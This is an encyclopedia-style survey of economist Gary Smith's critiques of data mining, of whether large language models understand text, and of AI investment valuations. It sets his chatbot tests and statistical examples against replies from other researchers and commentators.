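# Gary Smith's critiques of big data, large language models and AI investment

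## Gary Smith, the Walter Bradley Center and his three claims about AI

Gary Smith (born 1945) is an American economist and a critic of artificial intelligence. He joined Pomona College in California in 1981 and is now an emeritus professor there. He is also a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. Since 2018 he has argued that computers find patterns in data without understanding them. He later added that chatbots such as ChatGPT have the same fault, and that investors value the companies behind them at far more than those companies are likely to earn.

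### Career and books

Smith came to AI from finance and statistics. He earned his doctorate in economics at Yale in 1971 and taught there until 1978. Much of his research tests beliefs held by investors and sports fans. His faculty page, Pomona College's *Gary N. Smith*, lists some of the results: stocks that leave the Dow Jones Industrial Average generally do better than their replacements, and the companies singled out in the business bestsellers *Good to Great* and *In Search of Excellence* do not beat the market. He has also reported that stocks with clever ticker symbols do beat it. He tells others to distrust this sort of pattern until it holds up in new data, and he published on ticker symbols in 2009 and again in 2019.

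Five books carry his argument about data and AI:

- *The AI Delusion* (2018) warns that people think computers are smarter than humans and so let them make important decisions.
- *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019), with the Pomona graduate Jay Cordes, collects successes and failures from which data scientists can learn.
- *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), also with Cordes, explains why people see meaning in patterns that are mostly coincidence.
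- *Distrust* (2023) blames disinformation, data mining and "data torturing" (manipulating data until they give the desired result) for the damage to science's reputation.
- *Standard Deviations*, a 2014 book on misleading statistics, came out in 2024 in an edition whose subtitle adds AI and big data.

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called the examples in Smith's *The AI Delusion* lucid and accessible. The Washington Post's reviewer, quoted in Mind Matters' *Gary Smith’s New Book Reviewed in Washington Post*, found the remedies in his *Distrust* "well taken". Those remedies include more money for replication, courses in statistical literacy, and priority for studies that set out their plans in advance. This praise is for his work on data and science, and both books appeared before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the valuations he now attacks.

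### The Center, Mind Matters and Jeffrey Funk

The Walter Bradley Center is named after an engineer and professor who died in 2025. Its parent, the Discovery Institute, is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. The Center opened on July 11, 2018, seven weeks before *The AI Delusion* came out. Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, directs it. The Center publishes Mind Matters, the website where most of Smith's recent writing on AI appears. According to the site's *About* page, Marks hosts its podcast and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits its articles.

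The Walter Bradley Center openly states that its mission is to examine AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and the same phrase appears at the foot of Smith's articles. Its 2018 briefing paper, *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI*, defines human exceptionalism as the view that humans have a unique status in the created order, and traces it to the Judeo-Christian belief that God made humans alone in his image. On this view, human intellect differs from other minds in kind as well as degree. The paper also argues that computers can only execute algorithms, that Alan Turing proved no algorithm can perform certain tasks, and that human creativity appears to be one of those tasks. The Center concludes that humans will remain exceptional "forever". Turing's proof is sound, but it does not show that creativity is one of these tasks, and the paper offers no other proof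 that it is.

Jeffrey Funk, Smith's frequent co-author on AI and bubbles, is a fellow of the Center too. He taught the economics of new technologies at universities in Singapore, Japan and the United States, and is now a consultant. His book *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* appeared in 2024. In Mind Matters' *Why isn’t the AI bubble ‘Common Knowledge’ and Pop?* (2026), Funk sorts opinion on generative AI into three camps: those who expect rapid productivity gains, those who see a threat to human existence, and those who see perhaps the biggest financial bubble of all time. He puts himself in the last camp and says his doubts come largely from the heavy losses and low revenues of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

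### The basic terms

Smith uses "data mining" to mean searching data for statistical patterns without first stating a theory to test. He means it as a criticism, though many people in business use the term approvingly. Any large body of data contains correlations that arose by chance. City Journal's example is a correlation between temperatures in an obscure Australian town and American share prices. A program that only compares numbers cannot see, as a person can, that neither could plausibly cause the other. Such a spurious pattern will usually disappear in data that was not used to find it.

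A large language model (LLM) learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a 2025 Pomona College podcast, former Google engineer Mikey Dickerson explained the idea to Smith using the opening of the Gettysburg Address, where the most likely continuation of "Four score and seven" is "years ago". A program that repeats this step produces sentences, paragraphs and whole essays. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, made such programs famous.

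Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes its answers. On the podcast, Smith described this as people telling the model that an answer is bad and to try again, and he compared the result to a calculator following instructions. His description fits training on human examples and ratings, but it leaves out a method in which developers reward the model for results a computer can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Nobody supplies the steps in that method, so the comparison with following instructions is weaker.

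Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do cognitive tasks as well as people or better, unlike a program that can only play chess or only prepare tax returns. Smith doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI.

### The three claims

Put at its strongest, Smith's case runs as follows.

1. **Patterns without a theory are unreliable.** A computer can find a correlation but cannot tell whether it reflects a cause or a coincidence. If it is a coincidence, decisions that depend on it will go wrong once the pattern fades. Human judgment has to come in before anyone relies on the result.
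2. **LLMs find patterns in text, so they are unreliable too.** They do not know what words mean or how words relate to the world. They therefore cannot judge whether what they write is true, however confident it sounds. In Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion*, Smith presents this as the old problem in a new product: the hype has grown, but computers still cannot distinguish coincidence from causation.
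3. **Unreliable products cannot earn enough to justify AI valuations.** A share is worth the discounted value of a company's present and future profits. Businesses will not trust LLMs where mistakes are expensive, as in law, medicine and finance, and so customers will not pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that Smith (2025) thought necessary to justify the spending.

Each claim borrows support from the one before it, but the joints are looser than the sequence suggests.

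Smith's complaint about LLMs differs from his complaint about data mining. A chance correlation between Australian weather and American shares vanishes in fresh data, but most of the regularities that an LLM picks up from language persist, which is why it can write grammatical sentences that nobody has written before. Dickerson, who shares Smith's scepticism, spoke on the podcast of the "tremendous amount of non-random structure" in text. Smith objects that these patterns, though stable, are patterns among words, so a fluent sentence can still be false. If post-training or some other method made chatbots' answers dependable, he could be wrong about chatbots and still right about algorithms that pick stocks.

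The bubble claim is even more independent, and Smith's own writing is the best evidence for this. In Mind Matters' *LLMs Are Bad at Good Things, Good at Bad Things*, he allows that LLM companies may make "unseemly profits" from untrustworthy products, as tobacco companies did from addictive cigarettes, so unreliability does not guarantee losses. In *Speculation in Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, June 2026), he wrote that LLMs "are here to stay and will surely change our lives", and in the next sentence predicted a "frightful crash". His precedents are railroads, bicycles and airlines, all lasting inventions on which many investors lost heavily. He argues that the industry needs enormous capital and that no company has a durable advantage over its rivals. Even an excellent chatbot would not guarantee profits if customers could get an equally good one elsewhere for almost nothing.

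Each of Smith's three claims depends on different evidence. A chatbot that gives good answers is evidence against his view of LLMs but not against his warning about data mining, and it does not settle what OpenAI is worth. Similarly, a fall in AI shares would be weak evidence about whether LLMs can reason.

### Whether the case depends on human exceptionalism

Smith's own texts mostly show that his conclusions don't come from the Center's creed, though his affiliation invites that suspicion. His warning about data mining is ordinary statistics and applies to people as much as to machines. *The Phantom Pattern Problem* is largely about how people fool themselves. His bubble argument is ordinary finance. Readers of any religion or none can check both arguments.

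His claim about LLMs comes closest to the Center's position. In *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust*, published in Mind Matters, he writes that human brains "are not just computers", and he sees a qualitative difference between finding statistical patterns and making sense of the world. On the podcast he likened post-training to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The Center's briefing paper also cites Searle.

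But Smith does not claim that computers will never understand words. In the same article he says the solution is "for humans to find ways for computers to truly understand words", and adds that we are still far from that goal. He would not recommend looking for such ways if he thought this understanding impossible in principle. He also limits his forecast about jobs, saying that work that needs common sense and critical thinking is safe "for the foreseeable future". A statement on Mind Matters that AI "will never become conscious" has no such limit. Smith's arguments, then, rest on statistics, economics and a philosophical premise about what counts as understanding. That premise is open to dispute, but it does not require the Center's theology.

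### What Smith thinks is dangerous

Smith has described the danger in almost the same words since a 2018 talk, which Claremont McKenna College announced in *The AI Delusion* (2018). He says we wrongly think computers are smarter than us, and so we trust them with decisions they should not make. In an interview with Pomona College, *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he gives the examples of evaluating job applicants, approving loans, setting insurance rates and determining prison sentences.

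Smith worries that people defer to machines that are not capable enough to justify it, which can do harm even without further progress in AI. Many other people who worry about AI fear machines so capable that they outwit humans and escape their control.

Students have become his main example. He once hoped that chatbots would improve education by forcing teachers to drop questions about facts and teach critical thinking instead. He called that hope naive in *Yes, Large Language Models May Soon be Smarter than Humans…* (Mind Matters, May 2025). There he retold a friend's story about a professor who asked a class of 13 not to use ChatGPT for an essay. All of them promised but used it anyway, and none noticed that its answer was wrong.

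He had a similar shock in his own finance class. Early in the term, a team of students had correctly handled the time value of money, the principle that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar later. At the end of the term, he had teams ask chatbots questions and assess the answers. One question was whether to borrow $47,000 for a car over one year at 9 percent or over ten years at 1 percent. ChatGPT added up the interest on each loan and recommended the one-year loan.

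The example is well chosen because comparing total interest gives the wrong answer. With equal monthly payments, the interest comes to about $2,320 on the one-year loan and $2,410 on the ten-year loan, so the short loan looks slightly cheaper. But a borrower who can earn 5 percent a year on money not yet paid out should discount the later payments. The present value of the payments is about $38,800 for the ten-year loan and $48,000 for the one-year loan. The students corrected ChatGPT's arithmetic but accepted its method, although the time value of money was a central lesson of the course.

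These are anecdotes, and the one about the essays reached Smith third-hand. Neither compares students who use chatbots with students who do not, so they cannot show that chatbots made anyone worse at thinking. The car loan anecdote does show, more narrowly, that students who had just taken a course on the subject trusted a confident answer over what they had learned, which fits his warning well.

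Smith suspects that the companies want this dependence. OpenAI gave students free access to ChatGPT Plus from March 31 to May 31, 2025, when papers are due and students take final exams, and he argues that a company selling tutoring would have made the offer when classes began. By June 2026, his list of harms also included propaganda, scams, unreliable medical and psychological advice, and chatbots that replace human friends.

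## Why Smith distrusts patterns found by data mining

Smith's oldest complaint about AI is that data miners look for patterns first and come up with a theory afterward, if at all. Researchers traditionally state a theory and then collect data that could prove it wrong. Smith thinks that data mining yields mostly coincidences, and that computers now produce them in large numbers.

### Theory before data

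Smith's model of good practice is James Lind, a British ship's doctor whose 1747 trial he describes in Mind Matters' *Data Mining* (2020). Lind picked 12 sailors with scurvy, fed them the same diet, and gave each pair one of six supposed cures, including cider, vinegar, seawater and citrus fruit. The two who ate oranges and lemons did best, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. Smith faults the trial for having no untreated group, no random assignment, no blinding, and only two patients per remedy. He admires it anyway because Lind decided what to test before he saw any results.

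Smith contrasts this with a data miner, who would gather everything known about the sailors and might notice that the sick ones tended to have short last names and a fondness for pretzels. An inventive person could then come up with an explanation for either pattern. Doing so is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In the Mind Matters interview *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data*, Smith said that testing such an explanation on the data that suggested it is meaningless, because the explanation already fits those data.

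Smith's demand for a theory requires only a claim that someone states beforehand and that data could refute. A correct explanation of the cause can come later. Lind tested citrus as a treatment for scurvy well over a century before anyone knew about vitamin C.

### The case for letting the data speak

Smith often argues against Chris Anderson, a former editor in chief of Wired. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and that scientists could stop looking for models. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links to them, without asking why one page was better than another, and translated languages without "knowing" them. In biology, he pointed to J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and discovered thousands of species without knowing what they looked like.

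Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, with saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." According to Norvig, Anderson later admitted that he had been "going for a reaction".

Norvig's own position, which is harder to dismiss, is that any model of a messy subject such as language or human behaviour will be wrong somewhere, so a computer may as well learn one quickly from data instead of waiting for a person to work one out. He accepts that this still takes theory, since anyone who predicts the next coin flip from the last thousand assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. In *Big Data*, Succi and Coveney (2018) also want to tone down the boldest claims and combine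 big data with theory.

Smith also concedes in *Data Mining Fool's Gold* (2020) that data mining "sometimes discovers useful relationships". Hardly anyone, then, holds the extreme view he attacks. The disagreement is about how often mined patterns are useful and how to tell which ones are.

### The paradox of big data

Smith argues that the more variables researchers search, the less likely it is that a pattern they find will be useful, because useful relationships are limited in number while coincidences multiply as the data grow. He calls this the paradox of big data.

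As an invented example, suppose that 10 variables really help to predict something, and that a statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting each of them. Each useless variable has a 5 percent chance of passing the same test by luck. The search should then find eight useful variables however many variables it tests, but the number of useless ones that pass grows as it tests more of them.

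| Candidate variables | Useful ones found | False alarms | Useful share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 499.5 | 1.6% |

The result depends on keeping the number of useful variables fixed at 10. With 100 useful variables among 1,000 candidates, the share would stay at 64 percent. Smith's assumption is reasonable when researchers add whatever data they have, but less so when they choose the extra variables carefully.

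The paradox comes from extra variables, not extra observations, though people use "big data" for both. A medical researcher who asks the same few questions about ten times as many patients can set a stricter threshold for statistical significance and still detect real effects.

### Data torturing

A researcher can also find a coincidental pattern in just a few variables by analysing them in enough different ways. Researchers usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong if there were no real relationship. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". P-hacking means trying different periods, time lags or subgroups until the p-value falls below 0.05. Smith prefers the term "data torturing", after the economist Ronald Coase's remark that if you torture the data long enough, it will confess.

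Smith's example in *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices* (2023) is a study by the Yale economist Aleh Tsyvinski and a graduate student, Yukun Liu. They compared each week's Google searches for "bitcoin" with the average of the previous four weeks and looked for correlations with price changes one to seven weeks later. They did much the same with searches for "bitcoin hack", but without the four-week average. Smith thinks such specific choices suggest that they had tried others that worked less well, but he documents no discarded attempts.

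Smith's check on later data is better evidence. He and Owen Rosebeck found that the seven search correlations that had looked promising, out of 14, predicted no better than coin flips in the following year. Three of seven correlations with Twitter posts had also looked useful, but none of them held up.

In Smith's terms, Liu and Tsyvinski mined their data as well as tortured it. They correlated bitcoin prices with 810 other variables, including the Canadian dollar's exchange rate and share returns in the beer industry. Sixty-three of the results were significant at a looser 10 percent threshold, fewer than the roughly 81 that random numbers would have produced.

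Medical research has a similar problem. In Mind Matters' *New Book Takes Aim at Phantom Patterns “Detected” by Algorithms*, Smith cites John Ioannidis, who looked at 45 widely respected studies of treatments. Other researchers had retested 34 of them and confirmed only 20. Such studies normally begin with a hypothesis, so having one is evidently not enough to make a result reliable. Some journals now require the advance plans that Smith recommends, though he points out that a dishonest researcher could mine the data first and write the plan afterwards.

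### The "debt" strategy

Smith's best-known test concerns a way to beat the stock market with Google searches. Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley published it in Scientific Reports in 2013 as *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets*. They tracked searches for 98 terms from 2004 to 2011, and "debt" gave the best results. The rule was to sell the Dow Jones Industrial Average after a week in which searches for "debt" rose above their recent average, and to buy it after a week in which they fell below it. Warwick Business School, where Preis worked, announced returns of up to 326 percent. Holding the Dow would have earned 16 percent. Smith gives these returns as yearly rates of 23.0 and 2.2 percent.

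In the Mind Matters article *Ransacking Flawed Data For Hidden Treasures Seldom Ends Well* (2020), he reports applying the rule to the years after the study. From February 22, 2011 to the end of 2018, the strategy earned 2.81 percent a year, while buy-and-hold earned 8.60 percent. Smith calls this period seven years, but it is nearly eight. An investment of $100 would have grown to about $124 with the strategy and $191 with buy-and-hold.

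Smith blames the number of attempts. The researchers tried 98 terms with six different moving averages, which makes 588 strategies, or 1,176 if they also considered the reverse trading rule. Some of these were sure to look profitable by chance.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) had raised the same suspicion before most of the later data existed. In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, they ran a similar rule on the names of illnesses, classic cars and arcade games. They scored each keyword with a t-statistic, which measures how far a strategy's average return is from zero, relative to how much the returns vary. About one worthless strategy in 20 will score above 2 or below -2 by chance. In the original study, "debt" had scored 2.3 and "color" 2.2, though "color" attracted no comment. In the 2013 test, "bone cancer" scored 2.4 and the arcade game Moon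 Patrol 2.7. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also criticised the original researchers for not setting aside any data for a later test.

Smith's complaint about missing theory does not fit this case well. Preis and his colleagues chose terms related to finance, which Smith thinks sensible, and suggested that worried investors look for information before they sell. This explanation was plausible, but it did not make the pattern reliable, because they had tried hundreds of strategies and tested none of them on fresh data. Smith wants human judgment to weed out coincidences, but people would probably have kept "debt" and thrown out Moon Patrol, though there was no good reason to trust either.

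Google search data may still be useful to investors. Using other keywords and more elaborate methods, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found some predictive information, though they called the performance "not particularly impressive". In *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, Zhong and Raghib (2019) simulated a strategy that picked new search terms for every trade, and it returned 499 percent between 2008 and 2017. This is counter-evidence, but it is weaker than Smith's test because the designers of a simulation can adjust their method after seeing the results, whereas Smith tested a rule that others had already published.

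### Products built on mined patterns

Smith also collects commercial failures, some more convincing than others. The strongest example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, because people could check its predictions. After a promising start, it overestimated the number of cases in 100 of the next 108 weeks, by an average of nearly 100 percent, according to a passage from Smith in *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Google no longer publishes such predictions. They went badly wrong even though the pattern had a sensible cause, since people with flu do look up their symptoms.

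Gild sold software that rated programmers by their online activity. It found that several good programmers often visited a particular Japanese manga site, so it favoured other visitors to the site. Gild's chief scientist conceded that the relationship was not causal but defended it as a strong correlation, and added that the software kept changing its variables as correlations came and went. Smith replied on Mind Matters that causal relationships would not come and go. His Mind Matters article *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* quotes a former employee who wrote that customers "really, really hate the product". This is evidence that customers were unhappy, but nobody in Smith's account measured whether the people Gild recommended were worse programmers.

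The example of the insurer Admiral is even weaker evidence. Admiral planned to set car insurance rates for its firstcarquote product by analysing applicants' Facebook posts, but Facebook's lawyers blocked the plan before launch. Admiral never priced a policy this way, so the example can't count as a failed prediction, though there are good reasons to dislike a premium that depends on whether a driver likes Leonard Cohen. Smith's list also includes Yongqianbao, a Chinese lender that judged applicants partly by whether they kept their phones charged. It has since gone out of business, but companies close for many reasons, so this doesn't by itself show that its method failed.

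### Funds run by AI

Investment funds publish their returns, so they should provide a cleaner test. In Mind Matters' *Illusions*, Smith counts ten funds run entirely by AI up to December 31, 2024. All ten did worse than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, losing an average of 1.50 percent a year while the index gained 8.55 percent. Five had closed. Of another 44 funds in which people could overrule the AI, ten beat the index.

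These are bad results, and anyone who bought such a fund because of the AI label has reason to complain. But they are weaker evidence about data mining, because most funds run by people also trail the S&P 500 over long periods. Smith would need to compare AI funds with similar funds run by people, which his figures don't do. His figures also end before any of the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

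### Testing on fresh data

Machine-learning researchers usually reply that they set part of the data aside, look for patterns in the rest, and keep only those that also predict the part they set aside.

In the earlier illustration, a search of 10,000 candidates found 8 useful variables and about 500 useless ones. A fresh test with the same error rates would keep about 6.4 of the useful variables and 25 of the useless ones, raising the useful share from 1.6 percent to about 20 percent. A second fresh test would raise it to about 80 percent, but only about half of the original ten useful variables would remain. The calculation assumes that each test uses new data and that the useful variables stay useful.

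Smith agrees that researchers should test on fresh data but argues that this doesn't solve the problem. In *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* (2019), Smith had a computer fit 9,900 models of the S&P 500 to data from 2016, each using two of 100 variables that were in fact random numbers. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual index in 2016. In 2017 the correlation was –0.54, so the model tended to be wrong about the direction. Of the 129 models that had correlations above 0.90 in 2016, six did even better in 2017, which means they passed a test on fresh data purely by luck.

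The experiment makes strong chance correlations look more common than they usually are. The average correlation in 2016 was 0.73, and about 250 independent random draws would almost never track anything that closely. Smith's random series must have drifted up or down for long stretches, as share prices do, and two drifting series often seem related. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by predicting daily changes instead of the level of the index.

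His general point still holds. A useless variable has a 1 in 400 chance of passing two tests at the 5 percent level, so about 2,500 of a million useless variables would pass both. And if a researcher goes back for another pattern whenever one fails, the test data are no longer fresh because they have become part of the search.

Smith demonstrated this with Donald Trump's tweets, in work that Conversable Economist quotes. His program used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and uses each part to test a model fitted to the other nine. The program still predicted that Moscow's low temperature would be 3.30°F higher four days after Trump used the word "ever" more often. The remedy is to leave some data untouched until the search is over, then test the pattern on them once. That takes discipline, and in finance it can take years of waiting.

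Smith's argument is weaker when he treats a fading pattern as proof of coincidence, as he did with Gild, because real relationships can fade too. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed note that a trading method is likely to work better before its publication than a year or two later. If enough traders learn that prices rise on Fridays, they will buy on Thursdays and the pattern will disappear, even though it was never a coincidence. An investor who relies on a mined pattern loses money whichever way it fades, but a sound theory doesn't guarantee that a pattern will last.

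### Where learned patterns last

Learned patterns do predict well in spelling correction. Norvig explains that a program can learn to correct spelling from data, without linguists writing the rules by hand. The method relies on the assumptions that some words tend to follow others, that people go on using words about as often as before, and that small slips are more common than large ones. None of these is exactly true, but they are close enough for the job. Speech recognition and translation also did well, which Davis Marques, in notes on a 2009 article by Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira, attributes to the large supply of ready-made examples.

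Share prices differ from spelling mistakes in both respects. The "debt" researchers had fewer than 400 weeks of data for comparing hundreds of strategies, while a spelling program can learn from billions of words. Traders also change what they buy once they know of a pattern, whereas people don't misspell "receive" differently because a computer has learned to correct it.

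## Whether large language models understand what they write: Smith's tests and the replies

Smith extends his complaint about data mining from numbers to words. He argues that an LLM modeling only which words go together cannot determine whether a sentence is true. He has been testing chatbots with questions since 2022.

### Words without the world

The argument that computers do not understand what they process is older than ChatGPT. In a review of Smith's *The AI Delusion*, Edward Feser compared a computer to a slide rule, which does not comprehend the numbers on its surface. LLMs gave Smith more vivid examples. In November 2022 Meta let the public try its model Galactica, which wrote an encyclopedia entry on Bars, a bear that the Soviet Union had supposedly sent into space aboard Sputnik 2. The real passenger was a dog, Laika. In *Large Learning Models Are An Unfortunate Detour in AI*,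 Smith suggests that the error came from a Finnish breed called the Karelian Bear Dog.

Many developers hoped to fix such errors by scaling, that is, training larger models on more text with more computing power. Smith replied in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models: A Lack-of-Progress Report* (2025) that a model gains less from a second chemistry book than from the first, and less still from a tenth. He also tested GPT-5 on the comedian Will Rogers's joke that the "Okies" who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke works if the migrants were below average in Oklahoma but above average in California. GPT-5 identified the joke, but five of its six explanations were wrong because they treated the Californians as cleverer than the newcomers. Smith points out in Mind Matters' *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent* (2025)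 that correct explanations are all over the web, so a shortage of text was not the problem.

Smith credits post-training with improving LLMs dramatically, but he objects that experts cannot foresee every question and that many decisions depend on probabilities nobody can look up. In *No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason* (Mind Matters, 2025), he imagines a lawyer whose client faces a murder trial and has been offered a lighter sentence for a guilty plea. The lawyer weighs the evidence, the jury and how the client might do as a witness, then estimates the chances of each outcome. Smith says no conceivable amount of training would enable an LLM to give equally good advice.

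Smith blames the same weakness for real-world failures. On Mind Matters, he cites a lawsuit that Air Canada lost after its chatbot misstated bereavement fares, and a New York court's sanctions against lawyers whose ChatGPT-written filing cited non-existent cases. These examples show that the errors do harm, but not how common they are.

### Smith's tests

In 2022 Smith asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whether he could improve his test scores by studying after the test. It replied that "it couldn't hurt to try". In June 2023 ChatGPT told him that studying afterwards was unlikely to help, because the test was over. Smith acknowledged the improvement in his Mind Matters article *The LLM Deep Fake*, but predicted that novel questions would keep exposing the same ignorance.

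One of his suggestions was to change the number of doors in the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the player may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. Smith reports in Mind Matters' *Intelligence Requires More Than Following Instructions* (2025) that by March 2025 ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, could solve the puzzle with four, five or ten doors but failed with two. If the player picks door 1 and the host reveals a goat behind door 2, the prize must be behind door 1, yet ChatGPT put the chance of winning by switching at 50 percent. OpenAI's o1 had failed the same version in January, according to Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (2025).

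Smith's best-known test is "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the players rotate the empty grid a quarter turn before they start. This changes nothing, because the grid looks the same afterwards. In January 2025 he asked o1, DeepSeek, Copilot and Gemini Flash whether it would be better to rotate the grid to the right or the left, and which would be harder for experts. All four took the questions seriously. DeepSeek answered that a left turn would break experts' "muscle memory". In August GPT-5 correctly stated that rotation made no difference to strategy. But when Smith asked it to rank three rotations by how much they would confuse people, it ranked them and explained the ranking in detail. The transcript is in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…*.

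He also asked GPT-5 for a picture of a possum with five body parts labelled, and it got four of the labels wrong. Google's Gemini 3 labelled its possum correctly on two successive days, though the second picture had six labels. Smith suspected that Google had trained Gemini on his published example, so he asked it for six labels, then for a kangaroo and a rabbit. Gemini failed each time, and failed again when he repeated the original request.

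In October 2025 Smith asked five chatbots the first question from each of his two books of exercises, putting each question to them twice. In the statistics question, a Little League changes from six "majors" teams and six "minors" teams to seven and five. If the promoted players are above average in the minors but below average in the majors, average quality falls in both leagues. The finance question is about a machine that produces one dollar a year for ten years. The investment site Motley Fool had valued it at $3.52, which is the present value of $10 paid in ten years, discounted at 11 percent. The machine is worth about $5.89 because most of the money comes sooner.

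| Chatbot | Statistics question | Finance question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Copilot | 0 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| DeepSeek | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |

Half of the 20 answers were right, and every chatbot except Copilot contradicted itself on one of the questions. Smith argues in the Mind Matters article *Large Language Models: Inconsistent Because They’re Unintelligent* that a system would give essentially the same answer each time if it understood the question.

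### Weaknesses of the tests

The textbook test is the fairest of these because Smith took the first question in each book instead of looking for one that chatbots would fail, but it has very few questions. It also overlaps with his other tests. The Little League question is the Will Rogers joke in reverse, and the dollar machine depends on the time value of money, like the car loan he gave his students. He has used such exercises for over 50 years, but he doesn't report how many students get them right. Some of his students accepted ChatGPT's bad reasoning about the car loan, so people might not score well on these questions.

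Smith's possum test requires drawing as well as knowledge. One of Gemini's failed pictures included the label "vibarisaie". When Smith asked what that was, Gemini correctly identified it as a misspelling of "vibrissae", the scientific name for whiskers.

Smith conceded part of the problem in January 2026, after Gemini failed the request it had twice got right. He wrote in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* that he had changed his mind about what the experiment showed. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so answers vary even when nobody has retrained the model. He now says this creates problems in testing LLMs as well as in using them. The variation matters in practice because a customer who asks a chatbot once gets only one of its possible answers. But two tries cannot establish how often a model fails, or whether a new version is better.

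The wording of the prompt also matters. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who often publicises Smith's tests, posted the tic-tac-toe exchange in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). One reader told ChatGPT to be concise, and it replied that the grid's direction made no functional difference. A second reader got a correct explanation of the grid's symmetry from OpenAI's o3-mini, while a third got nonsense from the same model. A fourth complained that developers train chatbots to be agreeable and that Smith's prompts invited them to play along. Gelman answered that playing along was the point, since many people mistake it for understanding.

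Gelman also thinks the failures go out of date quickly. His post *Retroactively Validated Hype* describes a cycle in which a company claims that its AI can do something, Smith or someone else shows that it can't, and a year later it can. He expects engineers to look for general improvements rather than just patch the embarrassing answer. Readers of the post reported that newer models recognized the trick in the tic-tac-toe question and in a similar chess question, though one warned that the models might have gotten the published answers from their training data or online.

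### Altered problems

Researchers can avoid some of these weaknesses by altering many problems in the same way and counting the errors. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In an example from *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. The models did much worse on the altered problems than on the originals. This is better evidence than the possum example that the models of that time depended on familiar wording.

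Apple researchers followed this in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. The reasoning models did worse than ordinary LLMs on the simplest puzzles and better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest, even when the researchers supplied the method.

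Smith took this as confirmation of his view. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He blamed a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He said it would be interesting to revisit the results, but didn't cite a repeat of the experiment. A Santa Fe Institute study found reasoning models using superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles designed to test reasoning.

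### Understanding and reliability

The writer James Somers made the opposing case in the New Yorker, asking how convincing an illusion of understanding must be before people stop calling it an illusion. Smith replied on Mind Matters that a well-crafted illusion is still an illusion, and that a magician who seems to read minds on stage can't be trusted to read them elsewhere. Smith assumes the point in dispute here, since everyone already knows that the magician can't read minds. But his analogy does suggest a reasonable test, which is whether an ability shown in one setting also works in others.

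Somers also compared the brain's learning to drawing a line of best fit through scattered points. Smith objected that such a line predicts nothing unless there is a real regularity behind the points. But text does have regularities, and many of them come from regularities in the world it describes. A model that learned to predict text well enough might therefore form some internal picture of that world.

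In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out from its internal activity which pieces were where, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues trained a model on millions of turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, but the street map they recovered from it was distorted. An article on this work, republished by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that models may develop "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, instead of coherent mental models.

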